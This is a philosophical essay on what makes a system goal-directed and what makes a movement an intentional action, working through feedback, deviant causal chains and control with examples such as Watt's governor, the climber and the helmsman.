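Nagel answered by making an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with Watt's governor. When the governor is not attached to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, because no law of nature connects the two. Attaching the governor makes each speed correspond to a particular spread. Nagel added that if this correspondence were itself a law of nature, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

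Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also passes this test. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back. So the marble's return depends on how the system is put together as well as on the laws of nature.

This reply is not quite fair to Nagel, who could require that the corrections come from a part that can also work separately. An engine and a governor both survive being disconnected, and each can then vary without the other. Shattering the bowl, by contrast, leaves no working part that used to supply the corrections.

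However, some natural processes would pass this stricter test. In a warm climate, rain weathers rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and, over hundreds of thousands of years, cools the planet. Either the air or the rock could change without the other. Tugby thinks that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed. Anyone who finds this as implausible as attributing a goal to a marble will need another condition.

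### Complexity and feedback

Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system, the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau complicates his pendulum without giving it a goal. A steel weight hangs from a rubber band, under a balloon and above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the length of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

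Bedau is right that complexity alone does not make a system goal-directed, but his contraption is complicated in the wrong place, because the waterfall and the traffic affect how strongly the weight is pulled back without responding to where it is. A governor's arms, by contrast, respond to the engine's speed, which is how a change in load leads to a change in the valve.

Requiring negative feedback would capture this difference, and Tugby thinks it would exclude pendulums and marbles. But *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* argues that negative feedback does not distinguish the governor from simpler systems. Displacing a pendulum produces a force that reduces the displacement. To exclude the pendulum, one has to require that one part detect the error and another correct it. This brings back Wimsatt's problem, because whether a system has such parts depends on how one divides it up.

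### Whether the end must be good for something

Bedau concludes that adding more conditions of this kind will never work. He argues that the missing element is value, since the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not be good for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine.

Bedau supports this with cases in which the marble has a use. An animal might have a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, or people might test how stable a surface is by putting a marble in a bowl on top of it. The marble moves just as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. He denies that being part of a larger, more complicated system is enough to make the difference, because a solar system may contain a simple equilibrium system and still have no goals.

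He uses "good for" to mean good for something with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because a plant can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so nothing is good or bad for it.

In a note, Bedau says that value is only a necessary condition, and he loosens even this by allowing that the behaviour need not do any good if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. This covers people who pursue worthless things, but not every difficult case. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. Suppose a torpedo turns towards the crew that launched it and follows every swerve they make. This does nobody any good, and nobody intended it. Bedau could say that the torpedo's goal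 is still to hit the enemy and that it is malfunctioning. But the crew can best predict what it will do next by assuming that its goal is to hit them.

Bedau's view also implies that if rock weathering steadied the temperature in exactly the same way on two planets, but only one had living things that benefited, only the inhabited planet's cycle could be goal-directed. This is odd, but he would accept it, since he thinks a system's workings do not settle whether it has a goal. Anyone who takes goals to be features of the system itself will see this implication as a reason to reject his view.

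Bedau's two marbles may also show less than he suggests, because they seem to acquire a function, like a heart's, rather than a goal. The person testing the surface wants to know whether it is stable, and the marble helps her find out. A bridge is likewise good for the people who cross it, but it does not pursue anything. Value may well be part of why we care about the difference between a governor and a marble, but it does not distinguish the governor from the helmsman, because steadying an engine and steering a boat are both good for someone.

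### Missing goals and multiple goals

Definitions based on plasticity and persistence also have trouble with goals that are never reached. Lowell Nissen called them theories of "trial and success" because they identify a goal by watching a system reach it. But a missile that follows a decoy still had its original target as its goal, and scientists may spend years looking for an element that does not exist. Their search cannot be plastic in the required sense, because there are no alternative routes to a nonexistent element.

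Israel Scheffler raised this problem with the example of a dog shut in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog seems to be trying to get out, even if nobody ever opens the door. The obvious fix is to count getting out as the dog's goal if it would have left had the door opened. Nagel himself sometimes appealed to what would have happened, as when he said that the kidneys would have acted differently if there had been more water in the blood.

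But what would have happened is not always a good guide to the goal, because testing for a goal can remove it. If it is freezing outside, the dog may be trying to get out but stay in once it feels the cold on its nose. Tugby compares this with a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it, so no current would flow if someone touched the wire.

The definition could also require the dog to keep the same psychological state throughout the test. This doesn't help with Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey when its goal is to kill. The bird's state never changes, but something always interferes. Woodfield considered adding that there must be no obstacles. Tugby replies that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that if "obstacle" just means whatever prevents the outcome, the definition becomes trivial, because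 it means only that the bird would kill its prey unless something stopped it.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that a system may appear to have too many goals. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream if someone had put one down. We would ordinarily say it was waiting for a mouse, not for cream, but its actual and hypothetical behaviour fits both goals.

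With simple machines, further tests can often narrow down the possibilities. A governor usually keeps both the engine and the looms at a steady speed. If the belt to the looms slips, the governor keeps the engine steady while the looms slow down, so it is controlling the engine's speed. The cat is a harder case because it really is disposed to pursue both mice and cream, and we want to know which it is after now. We can't just answer that it wants a mouse, because Nagel's approach was supposed to do without wants. Some defenders of the approach have proposed that the system contains an inner representation of the goal, which raises the question of what it takes for a governor to represent anything.

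### Goals as dispositions

Tugby proposes that having a goal is itself a disposition, a property that a thing can have without ever showing it. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never gets wet. Many philosophers have tried to define dispositions by what would happen in various circumstances, and Tugby shows that these definitions face much the same counterexamples as similar definitions of goals. He concludes that we should take dispositions as basic. A system's disposition then explains what it would do in various circumstances, which is evidence of its goal.

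On this account, a goal-directed system has a disposition that is plastic and persistent, and its goal is whatever the disposition is directed at. This gives a good explanation of how a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. A homing missile in storage has a dormant disposition to hit a target. Launching the missile activates the disposition, and a decoy can make the missile miss without removing it. The account also allows for goals that nothing ever reaches. Tugby suggests that a disposition is directed at a type of outcome, which he thinks can exist even if no outcome of that type ever occurs. Not everyone who believes in dispositions accepts this. Some critics also object that being "directed at an end" is no easier to understand than having a disposition.

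Tugby's account does less to solve the problem of multiple goals. The cat is disposed both to catch mice and to drink cream, so we still need to know which disposition it is acting on. Tugby discusses a similar case, a doctor who is physically able to heal people and to murder them. He says that only the power to heal is immediately available to her, because she is benevolent. This is plausible, but it relies on her character. To say the same of the cat, we would presumably have to mention what it wants.

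Impossible goals are a further problem for Tugby's account. Someone may try to make a spaceship go faster than light, but it is odd to say that anything has the power to do that. Tugby considers allowing dispositions to be directed at physically impossible outcomes. He also considers limiting his account to cases without intentional action and treating intentional action as a separate kind of goal-directedness. He sees a disadvantage in this second option because it gives up a single account. But explaining how a person differs from a governor might require two kinds of goal-directedness.

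In the marble's case, Tugby is inclined to accept that a system can have a goal even if it is only slightly plastic and persistent.

### Direction by a larger structure

The biologist Daniel McShea argues in *Upper-directed systems* (2012) that a goal-directed system moves within a larger external structure that guides it without fixing its exact path. For a bacterium swimming towards food, this structure is a chemical gradient, and for a homing torpedo, it is the sound of a ship. This explains plasticity, because the gradient can guide the bacterium from anywhere within a wide area. It also explains persistence, because a bacterium that strays is usually still inside the gradient, which can guide it back.

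McShea's approach makes the marble less of a problem. Gravity and the bowl guide the marble but leave it very little freedom, so it belongs at the low end of a scale of goal-directedness. His approach also helps with some cases where the goal is missing or where there could be several. A torpedo chasing a decoy is following a real sound, even though there is no ship. If the smell of mouse keeps the cat at the hole, then mouse and not cream is guiding its behaviour, whatever it would have done if someone had brought cream. But if the hole has no smell and the cat is there only in hope, nothing outside the cat explains what it is waiting for. McShea also treats wants as larger structures inside the animal that guide its smaller movements. This may be right, but in such cases the explanation again depends on what the animal wants.

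The governor fits McShea's picture less easily because, in one respect, it is a small part directing the larger engine that contains it. The speed at which the engine settles depends largely on the length of the governor's arms and the setting of its linkage. One could also say that the engine directs the governor, since the engine is much larger and drives the governor's arms round.

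## Intentional action as behaviour that an intention controls

Causal theories of action hold, roughly, that a movement is an intentional action if a suitable intention, or a suitable belief and desire, causes it. Suppose someone intends to skip breakfast but then misses it only because they forgot about it. These theories correctly imply that the person did not skip breakfast intentionally, since the intention did not cause them to miss it. However, an intention can cause exactly what someone intended without that person doing it intentionally.

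### The right result in the wrong way

Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed* (Adams, 1989) describes a man whose intention to drop a precious vase makes him shake so badly that he drops it. In both cases a state of mind causes the result the man had in mind, but neither man lets go on purpose. Philosophers call this kind of route from an intention to its result a deviant causal chain. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013), Davidson admitted that any attempt to state sufficient conditions for intentional action would run into this problem.

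Markus Schlosser suggested that the intention must cause the movement because of its content, meaning what the person intends to do. He thought that nervousness breaks this connection because nervousness has no content. Di Nucci replies that the climber grows nervous because of what he intends. An intention to have a drink after the climb would, if anything, have calmed him. So the content of the climber's intention does affect what happens, though not in the way it would if he let go on purpose.

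A causal chain can also go wrong after the person has finished moving. In another of Adams's examples, a man shoots at a burglar and misses badly, but the bullet glances off a brass lamp post and hits the burglar. The philosopher Myles Brand would exclude this case because he thinks an intention contains a plan. The man's plan did not include the lamp post, so on Brand's view he did not shoot the burglar intentionally.

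Di Nucci objects that one can always get around solutions of this kind by building a new deviant case around a more detailed plan. Suppose the plan is for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest. It does, but her bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. Adding more detail to the plan would exclude the knife, but the plan would soon contain more than anyone firing a gun has in mind. Even a perfect match with the plan is not enough. Di Nucci imagines a bullet that follows its planned path exactly, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and steers it. He argues that the gunman lacks control over the bullet, just as the climber lacks control over his grip.

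Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* that we need no general criterion for telling deviant chains from normal ones. That may be true if we only want to classify cases, since people mostly agree about the climber. But it doesn't help with a governor, where we want to know what the person has that the machine might lack.

### Three conditions for control

Adams proposes that a person does something intentionally if and only if three conditions hold. First, she intends to do it. Second, a feedback loop controls her movements by comparing new information from them with the intention and correcting any errors. Third, the movements that produce the result causally depend on this feedback. For example, someone who intends to fill a cup nearly to the brim meets these conditions if she watches the tea rise and tips the pot back in time because of what she sees.

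The loop has to stay intact until the person's own part in the action is over, which for Adams means until she has finished moving. In his examples, the loop breaks if someone holds her arm still, so that she cannot act, or blindfolds or anaesthetises her, so that she cannot tell what she has done. It also breaks if false information makes her believe she has done one thing when she has done another.

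The man with the vase fails the condition that his movements depend on feedback, because his nervousness is enough to make him drop the vase whatever he sees or feels of his hands. Adams adds that the man could not have avoided dropping it even if he had changed his mind. This is a useful test, because someone who is dropping a vase on purpose can usually change her mind and keep hold of it until her fingers open.

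The ricocheting bullet is a harder case for the model as Adams states it here, although he applies the model to other deviant chains elsewhere. Suppose the man aims carefully, correcting his arm as he goes, but the sights are bent. The loop is intact until he pulls the trigger, and his movements depend on it, so he seems to meet all three conditions. A natural repair is to require that the corrections make the right difference to the result. The shot fails this requirement because, if the burglar had been standing a metre further left, the man would have aimed further left, but the lamp post would not have sent the bullet a metre further left.

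Adams's main concern is a case invented by Alfred Mele, in which something goes wrong before the person forms the relevant intention. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test, and he circles letters on the question sheet before filling in the matching spaces on an answer sheet. He is confident that the answer to question 45 is "bee", a word printed next to the letter "a", but by a slip of the pencil he circles "b". By luck, "b" is correct. Later he sees the circled "b" and fills in the matching space on the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer. He succeeds, and nothing odd happens between this intention and his hand, or between his hand and the mark on the paper.

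Adams agrees that Fred filled in the space intentionally, but denies that he intentionally answered the question correctly. Fred's sub-goal had been to circle the letter next to "bee". When he saw the circled "b", he confused the letter with the word and took it as a sign that he had succeeded, so he made no correction. Adams counts this as a break in the feedback loop. He adds that the false belief itself is not what matters, since the man with the vase loses control without believing anything false.

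This diagnosis is plausible, but we can't reach it by tracing signals alone. Fred's eyes are working, and he can see that he has circled a "b". The loop has failed only because he meant to circle the letter beside "bee". If he had meant to circle "b", the same feedback would have been what he needed. So we have to know what someone intends before we can say whether his feedback loop is working.

### Guidance without intervention

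Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance while it happens, not on its causal history. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so.

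Frankfurt held that a purposive movement is an action only if the person guides it. He called behaviour purposive if something stands ready to adjust its course against interference, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. A governor seems to meet this definition, because the disconnected loom explains why the engine speeds up, but the linkage is needed to explain why the valve narrows. The dilation of a person's pupils in fading light is also purposive, but it is not her action, because a mechanism in her body guides it and she does not.

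The driver fits Adams's model fairly well. He is watching the road, and the lack of corrections shows only that he has found no error. A governor's valve also stays where it is while an engine runs steadily under a constant load.

It is less clear that being able to intervene is enough for guidance. The paper *Agentially Controlled Action* uses breathing as a counterexample. Sensors in the brainstem and near the large arteries track the gases in the blood. When these depart too far from what the body needs, a centre in the brainstem changes the depth and rhythm of breathing. The person usually does none of this, though she can intervene at any moment by holding her breath or taking a deeper one. If the ability to intervene were enough to make a movement an action, her ordinary breathing would be an action, even while she slept.

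*Agentially Controlled Action* concludes that people control only the movements in which they intervene, and that they intervene constantly, through many small adjustments. On this view, a person absorbed in a book does not control her breathing, but neither does a driver who makes no adjustments control his car, which is hard to believe. Frankfurt's defenders could instead stress that the driver is prepared to intervene as well as able to, because he is watching the car with a destination in mind, whereas the reader is not watching her breath. This reply is better, but it relies on what the driver has in mind, so it is no longer obvious that guidance is possible without an intention.

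### Whether control needs an intention

Mele similarly argued in 1997 that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about how it should move. It is then natural to say that he is coasting because he wants to, and to take this "because" causally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several other defenders of the causal theory who hold that it can explain guidance.

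Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that the driver might intend to coast. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, and leaves the car alone because coasting does not interfere with that. He has no intention *not* to coast, but the absence of an intention is not a state of mind that could cause anything.

Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Suppose a bystander sees a child drowning and does not jump in. Sartorio argues that the best explanation is that he did not form an intention to jump, rather than that he formed an intention not to. Di Nucci treats the driver's not steering as a similar omission. If he is right, we can explain why the driver does not steer without supposing that the driver intends not to.

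These arguments show that the driver need not intend to coast, but they do not show that he could guide the car without intending anything. Di Nucci allows that the driver's readiness to step in may require an intention to get home. On Adams's model, this intention would give the driver something to compare the car's course with. Someone who did not mind where the car went would have no errors to correct, however alert he was. Di Nucci is really arguing against the requirement that each intentional action have a cause whose content refers to that action, and a control theorist could drop that requirement.

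### Movements too fast to correct

Some movements end before the person can get any sensory feedback on them. Adams mentions the objection that every action seems to become "purely ballistic" at some point, like a shell that has left the gun. A partial answer is that control need last only as long as the person's own contribution. An archer controls her aim and release, so her shot can be intentional even though she cannot steer the arrow.

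This does not help if the movement is ballistic, as when someone snaps her fingers. Adams and Mele, in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, point out that control of movement involves open-loop feedback as well as negative feedback from the senses. For instance, the brain can use a copy of the command it sends to the muscles without waiting to learn how the movement went. Adams and Mele add that perception, rather than the intention, carries information about how the body is moving.

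Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, distinguish three levels of intention. A "distal" intention, such as the intention to attend a conference, keeps an action in line with the person's reasons and other plans. A "proximal" intention fits the plan to the situation she now perceives. A "motor" intention specifies details such as how to grip a cup, which depends on whether she means to drink from it or turn it upside down. Corrections at the motor level are mostly automatic and quicker than deliberate ones.

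Mylopoulos and Pacherie use the motor level to explain many deviant causal chains. For example, a man who intends to kneel and propose marriage is so overcome when he sees his beloved that he sinks to his knees. His intention causes the right movement, but not through a motor intention. The missing motor intention is probably what makes this case deviant. But this explanation is incomplete as a general solution, because strong emotion might conceivably cause a motor intention too, and we would then have to say that it had done so in the wrong way.

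Motor intentions do not solve the problem of the finger-snap either. If nothing could have corrected the movement once it started, it does not meet the feedback condition, although the person plainly snapped her fingers on purpose. Feedback from earlier attempts may have taught her how to do it, but then her control consists in an ability she brings to the movement, not in anything that happens during it.

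### Control that runs through another person

Christopher Peacocke described a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that she moves as she intended. Peacocke thought the movement was not the patient's action, because people must originate their own actions. He proposed that the causal chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions.

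John Bishop found this too strict. Suppose an assistant holds together the two ends of a wire that connects the patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional act of holding the wire, yet the patient still seems to move her own arm. Bishop distinguished this case from the neurophysiologist's by who has control. He required the movement to be sensitive to the intention, so that over a wide enough range, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. He also required that if the process involves feedback, the signal must go back to the patient's own mind if it goes to anyone's. This second condition rules out the neurophysiologist, who receives the signal in the patient's place, but not the assistant, who leaves it alone.

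In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Jesús Aguilar objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient as well. Bishop's conditions would then hold, but Aguilar thinks the chain would still be deviant. There is reason to doubt this, because a neurophysiologist who faithfully relays every signal in both directions is doing much the same job as the assistant with the wire. The remaining problem seems to be that he decides each time whether to produce the movement, which Bishop's conditions do not mention.

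Aguilar's other counterexample is more damaging. Mirrors and fake images could give a woman false visual feedback about her body while she happens to move exactly as she intended. The signal reaching her mind would not come from her movement. Adams's version of the model handles this case better, because he requires the movements themselves to provide the information. Aguilar expects any such requirement to run into difficulties familiar from the theory of knowledge. For instance, a technician might watch the woman's hand and choose fake images to match it. Her movements would then be a source of the images, but by a route that could go wrong at any moment.

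### Success that a person could repeat

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, doubts that naming a particular mechanism will ever solve the problem, because any mechanism can work deviantly. He makes this point against Wayne Wu, who explains control by the way intentions direct attention. Wu requires the link between intention and attention to be "appropriate", and Shepherd replies that what makes the link appropriate is what we wanted to understand.

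Shepherd's own account begins with a case of luck, in which Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, just as he intended. To find out whether Frankie controlled the hit, we would ask if he could do it again. Shepherd therefore measures a person's control over carrying out a plan by how often she would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances, such as slightly faster pitches or more tired muscles. In an example from his earlier paper, *The Contours of Control*, Bill throws 100 times at a bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control for an exact hit is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control for those easier goals are 0.46 and 0.82.

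To decide whether a particular success was deviant, Shepherd starts from the actual situation, including the person's nerves and tiredness, and considers how it could have varied. He calls the behaviour non-deviantly caused if it meets three requirements:

- It matches the plan about as closely as this person normally manages in such circumstances.
- It comes about by a causal route that leads to that degree of match often enough when the person takes it.
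- The plan is among its causes.

Shepherd's account excludes the bullet case because shots that go wide seldom bounce off a lamp post and hit the burglar. The account does not require correction during the movement, so it also covers the finger-snap. Shepherd does not claim to cover cases like Fred's, where the problem arises before the intention forms.

Shepherd's account also improves on Bishop's idea of sensitivity. Against such views, Erasmus Mayr cites a pitcher who intentionally throws at 70 miles per hour but would have thrown just as fast had he meant to throw at 69 or 71. He also compares a man who can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, with a man who lacks the ability but wiggles them this time by a fluke. Neither man's movement varies with fine differences in his intention. Shepherd can still distinguish the two men, because only the first could do it again.

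But a system can succeed reliably without control. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced so precariously on a pin that any movement will make it fall. The angel's intentions produce random movements, so whenever it intends to fall, it falls. Because this would happen every time, Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviantly caused, and says that success is sometimes easy. The same reasoning is a problem for the case of the climber. If his grip is so weak that any tremor would make him lose the rope, then nervousness would very reliably make him let go. Shepherd answers that the climber may have planned to let go in some particular way, in which case he has not followed his plan. This answer doesn't cover a climber who had no particular way in mind.

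Adams's question about the vase is a better guide here. If the climber changed his mind once the trembling began, he would still drop the man. Shepherd's measure does not capture this because it holds the plan fixed and varies everything else. For an action that takes any time, control seems to include being able to stop or do something else if the person's intention changes. This ability need not last until the movement is complete, as in a finger-snap, but the person must at least have been able to refrain from starting.

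### Intending exactly what one does

On Adams's model, someone does something intentionally only if they intend to do that very thing. Philosophers call this requirement the Simple View. Adams and Hugh McCann defend it, while Michael Bratman, Gilbert Harman and Robert Audi reject it. Many opponents hold that intentional action requires only some relevant intention, which may be an intention to do something else.

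Mele argues against the Simple View with the example of Alice, who is mowing her lawn. Each step she takes seems intentional, but it is doubtful that she has a separate intention for every step. Her intention to mow the lawn can be enough to control them. Santiago Amaya replies that Alice doesn't care about most of these steps individually. If she left one out and still mowed the lawn as she intended, she would have made no mistake. He therefore prefers to call such steps non-intentional.

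Harman's sniper case also challenges the Simple View. A sniper shoots at a soldier, knowing that the noise will alert the enemy, though he does not want it to. Harman says that the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally. Mele and Paul Moser say that he does so neither intentionally nor unintentionally, since he is not aiming to alert them but does not do it by accident either. Shepherd would be content to say that he alerts them knowingly, which may be all we need to blame him. Adams and Mele add that even if Harman is right, the sniper still alerts the enemy partly through something he does intend, such as firing at the soldier.

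If the enemy failed to notice the shot, the sniper would do nothing to correct this, so he is not controlling for the alarm. Alice, by contrast, would recover her footing if she stumbled, but she would be correcting her progress across the lawn, for which a longer step or two short ones would do just as well. Similarly, a governor that holds an engine at a steady speed may leave its valve half open, but it does not regulate for a half-open valve.

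On this test, Alice controls her mowing but not each particular step. That supports Amaya only if people do intentionally just what they control for, which Mele would deny. If Alice's nervous system specifies each step in advance, she may still have an intention for every step, depending on whether these specifications, called motor intentions, count as intentions. Critics say they do not, partly because we have little conscious access to them and they do not interact freely with our beliefs. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that motor intentions still represent goals and bring them about, and that higher-level intentions keep them consistent with the rest of what the person is doing.

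### A set point in place of an intention

If we replace the intention in Adams's first condition with a set point, Watt's governor meets his other two conditions, even though no separate part of it stores the set point. Its feedback loop corrects the engine's speed, and the steady running depends on those corrections.

A case like the dropped vase can also arise with the governor. Suppose the valve has rusted in place and the engine starts to race. The violent shaking jolts the valve free, and it happens to stick again at the right opening. An error in speed has led to the right speed, but the governor has not regulated anything. The distinction between regulation and luck applies to machines as well as to people, so it does not explain why only people act intentionally.

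Control theorists would not see this as a problem. Adams and Mele hoped for a single model of all goal-directed behaviour, with suitable changes for different kinds of system. Shepherd agrees that things other than agents can have control, and says that engineers and biologists use the word much as he does. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The control model has the advantage of starting with something that simple systems share.

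This account still has to explain what the simple systems lack. Frankfurt answers that the person, rather than some mechanism inside her, must do the guiding. Shepherd likewise requires that the plan belong to the agent rather than to one of her subsystems, though he relies on an intuitive grasp of the difference. The distinction works reasonably well for breathing, where there is a person as well as a brainstem. It doesn't help with the steam engine unless we already know what would make a machine an agent.

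Shepherd also requires that a plan represent something as to be done, and that the plan move the agent towards that partly because of what it represents. A helmsman's intention to hold a heading seems to meet this requirement. The length of a governor's arms also helps determine where the system ends up, but whether it represents anything is much less clear. If the helmsman steers intentionally and the governor does not regulate intentionally, the reason must be whatever makes the helmsman's intention more than a value from which to measure error.

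## What a causal explanation leaves for an intention to explain

People use intentions differently from set points when they explain behaviour. Most people would say that a helmsman turned the wheel because he wanted to hold his course, even if they had a complete physiological account of the movement. Philosophers disagree about what "because he wanted to" adds to such an account. Some think it names one of the movement's causes, and others think it gives a different kind of explanation.

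### A special question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe distinguished intentional actions from other things people do by whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them. In this sense, an answer gives a reason for acting. One of her examples is a man working a pump handle. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he may answer that he is pumping water into the house. If asked why he is doing that, he may add that he is doing it to poison the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing on purpose.

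The question "Why?" does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing. Someone may know that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's plank. He can then reject the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" by saying that he didn't know he was. The question also does not apply if he can name only a cause. A man who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump can explain the accident, but he has no reason to give for it. But "For no particular reason" does answer the question. Anscombe compared it with answering "none" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket.

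A governor's inability to answer questions does not show that it has no intentions, since a cat cannot answer them either, and Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions they cannot express. People, too, cannot always fully explain what they do. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss was for, but not why a kiss should console him. Butterfill thinks that she acts as she does because a kiss is in fact a reasonable way to console Tom, and that dogs, rats and infants also act purposively in this way. He distinguishes this from cases in which the agent's awareness of her reasons helps to cause the action. If he is right, Anscombe's question works best for people who can say why their means should work, and something else must make the rat's behaviour purposive.

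### Having a reason and acting on it

An answer to Anscombe's question can be sincere and still be wrong. In the 1963 paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles. The poisoner wants both to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. Since he has both reasons, and either would make sense of the poisoning, there must be some further fact about which one he acted on. Davidson held that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action.

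Many philosophers once thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites Gilbert's decision as a cause. Under Wittgenstein's influence, they thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver is approaching the turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows how, so we can understand his raised arm as a signal. Davidson replied that these facts show that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

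For Davidson, the "primary reason" for an action is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who exercises to lose weight wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help. Saying that she exercises because she wants to lose weight shows what counts in favour of exercising from her point of view, and also identifies a cause. An explanation of why a valve closed need only identify a cause.

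One objection to the view that desires cause actions is that causes seem to require laws, and there is no strict law that people who want to lose weight exercise. Davidson agreed that such generalisations cannot be sharpened into laws that give reliable predictions. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows why it broke without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it might describe them in different terms. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. In the same way, the law connecting a desire with an action might be a neurological one that does not mention desires.

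Davidson was surely right that something must distinguish the reason someone acts on from the other reasons she has. His argument that causation does this rests largely on the lack of a satisfactory alternative, so his opponents could answer him by finding another way to distinguish that reason. Causation is also not enough by itself, as the climber's deviant causal chain shows.

### Explaining behaviour by its end

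Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor, who criticised Rosenblueth and Wiener) argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that teleological explanation is a distinct kind of explanation, in which behaviour occurs because the goal requires it in the circumstances. He denied that an intention is an ordinary causal antecedent. An ordinary cause could occur without its effect, he argued, but it is "part of what we mean" by intending something that we do it unless something interferes (quoted in Malcolm, *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, 1968). Yet Taylor also held that a person's intention must bring about her behaviour if it is to be an action in the full sense. Malcolm found this puzzling, since "brings about" is a synonym for "causes".

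Davidson had already answered this kind of argument. How we describe two events affects whether they are connected by meaning, but not whether one caused the other. If a spark caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the spark still caused the fire.

Arthur Collins tried to explain actions without mentioning their causes. As Grigore (2022) describes in *Explaining Actions*, he treated action as a kind of compensation. A thermostat compensates for changes in temperature, and a helmsman compensates for winds and currents that would push his boat off course. For Collins, we explain why the helmsman turned the wheel by citing the outcome (a steady course) and his readiness to overcome obstacles to it. Collins thought that people who give reasons are not talking about causes such as desires, though he did not deny that the helmsman wants to hold his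 course or that this desire may help to produce the movement.

Most actions do not keep anything steady. Collins suggested that someone who switches on a light is compensating for the fact that it would not have come on by itself. This is rather strained. His better point is that giving a reason for an action implies that the person would have done something else if the action had failed. If the light had not come on, she might have changed the bulb.

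Grigore objects that Collins does not explain what makes something compensation. A system whose temperature stays constant only because nothing outside affects it is not compensating for anything. In a thermostat, there is a causal connection between the change in the room and the correction. Collins thought that bodies and machines needed such a connection, since otherwise the right correction would accompany the right threat only by coincidence or a miracle. But he left open whether the wind causes the helmsman to turn the wheel. He thought it enough that the wind "prompts" the turn, so that the helmsman would not have turned the wheel if the wind had not shifted. As Grigore says, this assumes a connection without describing it. The gap is serious because compensation is what the helmsman and the thermostat have in common. If the helmsman is prompted to respond while the thermostat is caused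 to, Collins needs to explain the difference.

Davidson's problem also remains. Grigore quotes an example from the philosopher G. F. Schueler, who imagines going to a coffee house when he wants both to see a friend and to get out of his office. Going there satisfies both desires, so the outcome does not show which was his reason.

Scott Sehon offers a fuller answer in *Teleological Realism* (2005). According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon takes "she did this in order to bring about that" to be a basic form of explanation rather than a disguised report of a cause. Sehon identifies a person's goals by two principles: agents act in ways appropriate for achieving their goals, and their goals are of value, both given their circumstances and what they know, believe and want. To find Schueler's reason, we would ask what he would have done if the friend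 had been away or had come to the office instead. His goal is the one that makes the best rational sense of all these answers.

Sehon also uses the principles to decide what counts as an agent. He excludes heat-seeking missiles and plants that turn towards the sun, because we can replace talk of their goals with causal explanations. Presumably he would exclude the governor for the same reason. He excludes wasps too, since a wasp is unlikely to have a system of values. Cats qualify because their behaviour is much richer, and because things like eating and going outside plausibly have value from a cat's point of view.

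Stoutland objects that many reasons are not goals. Someone who waves back at a friend is responding to something that has already happened, and she need not be trying to achieve anything further. When we call her movement a wave, we already say what she intended by it, and her friend's wave explains why she did it. Stoutland thinks we distort such cases if we force them into the form of means and ends, for example by insisting that she waved in order to be friendly.

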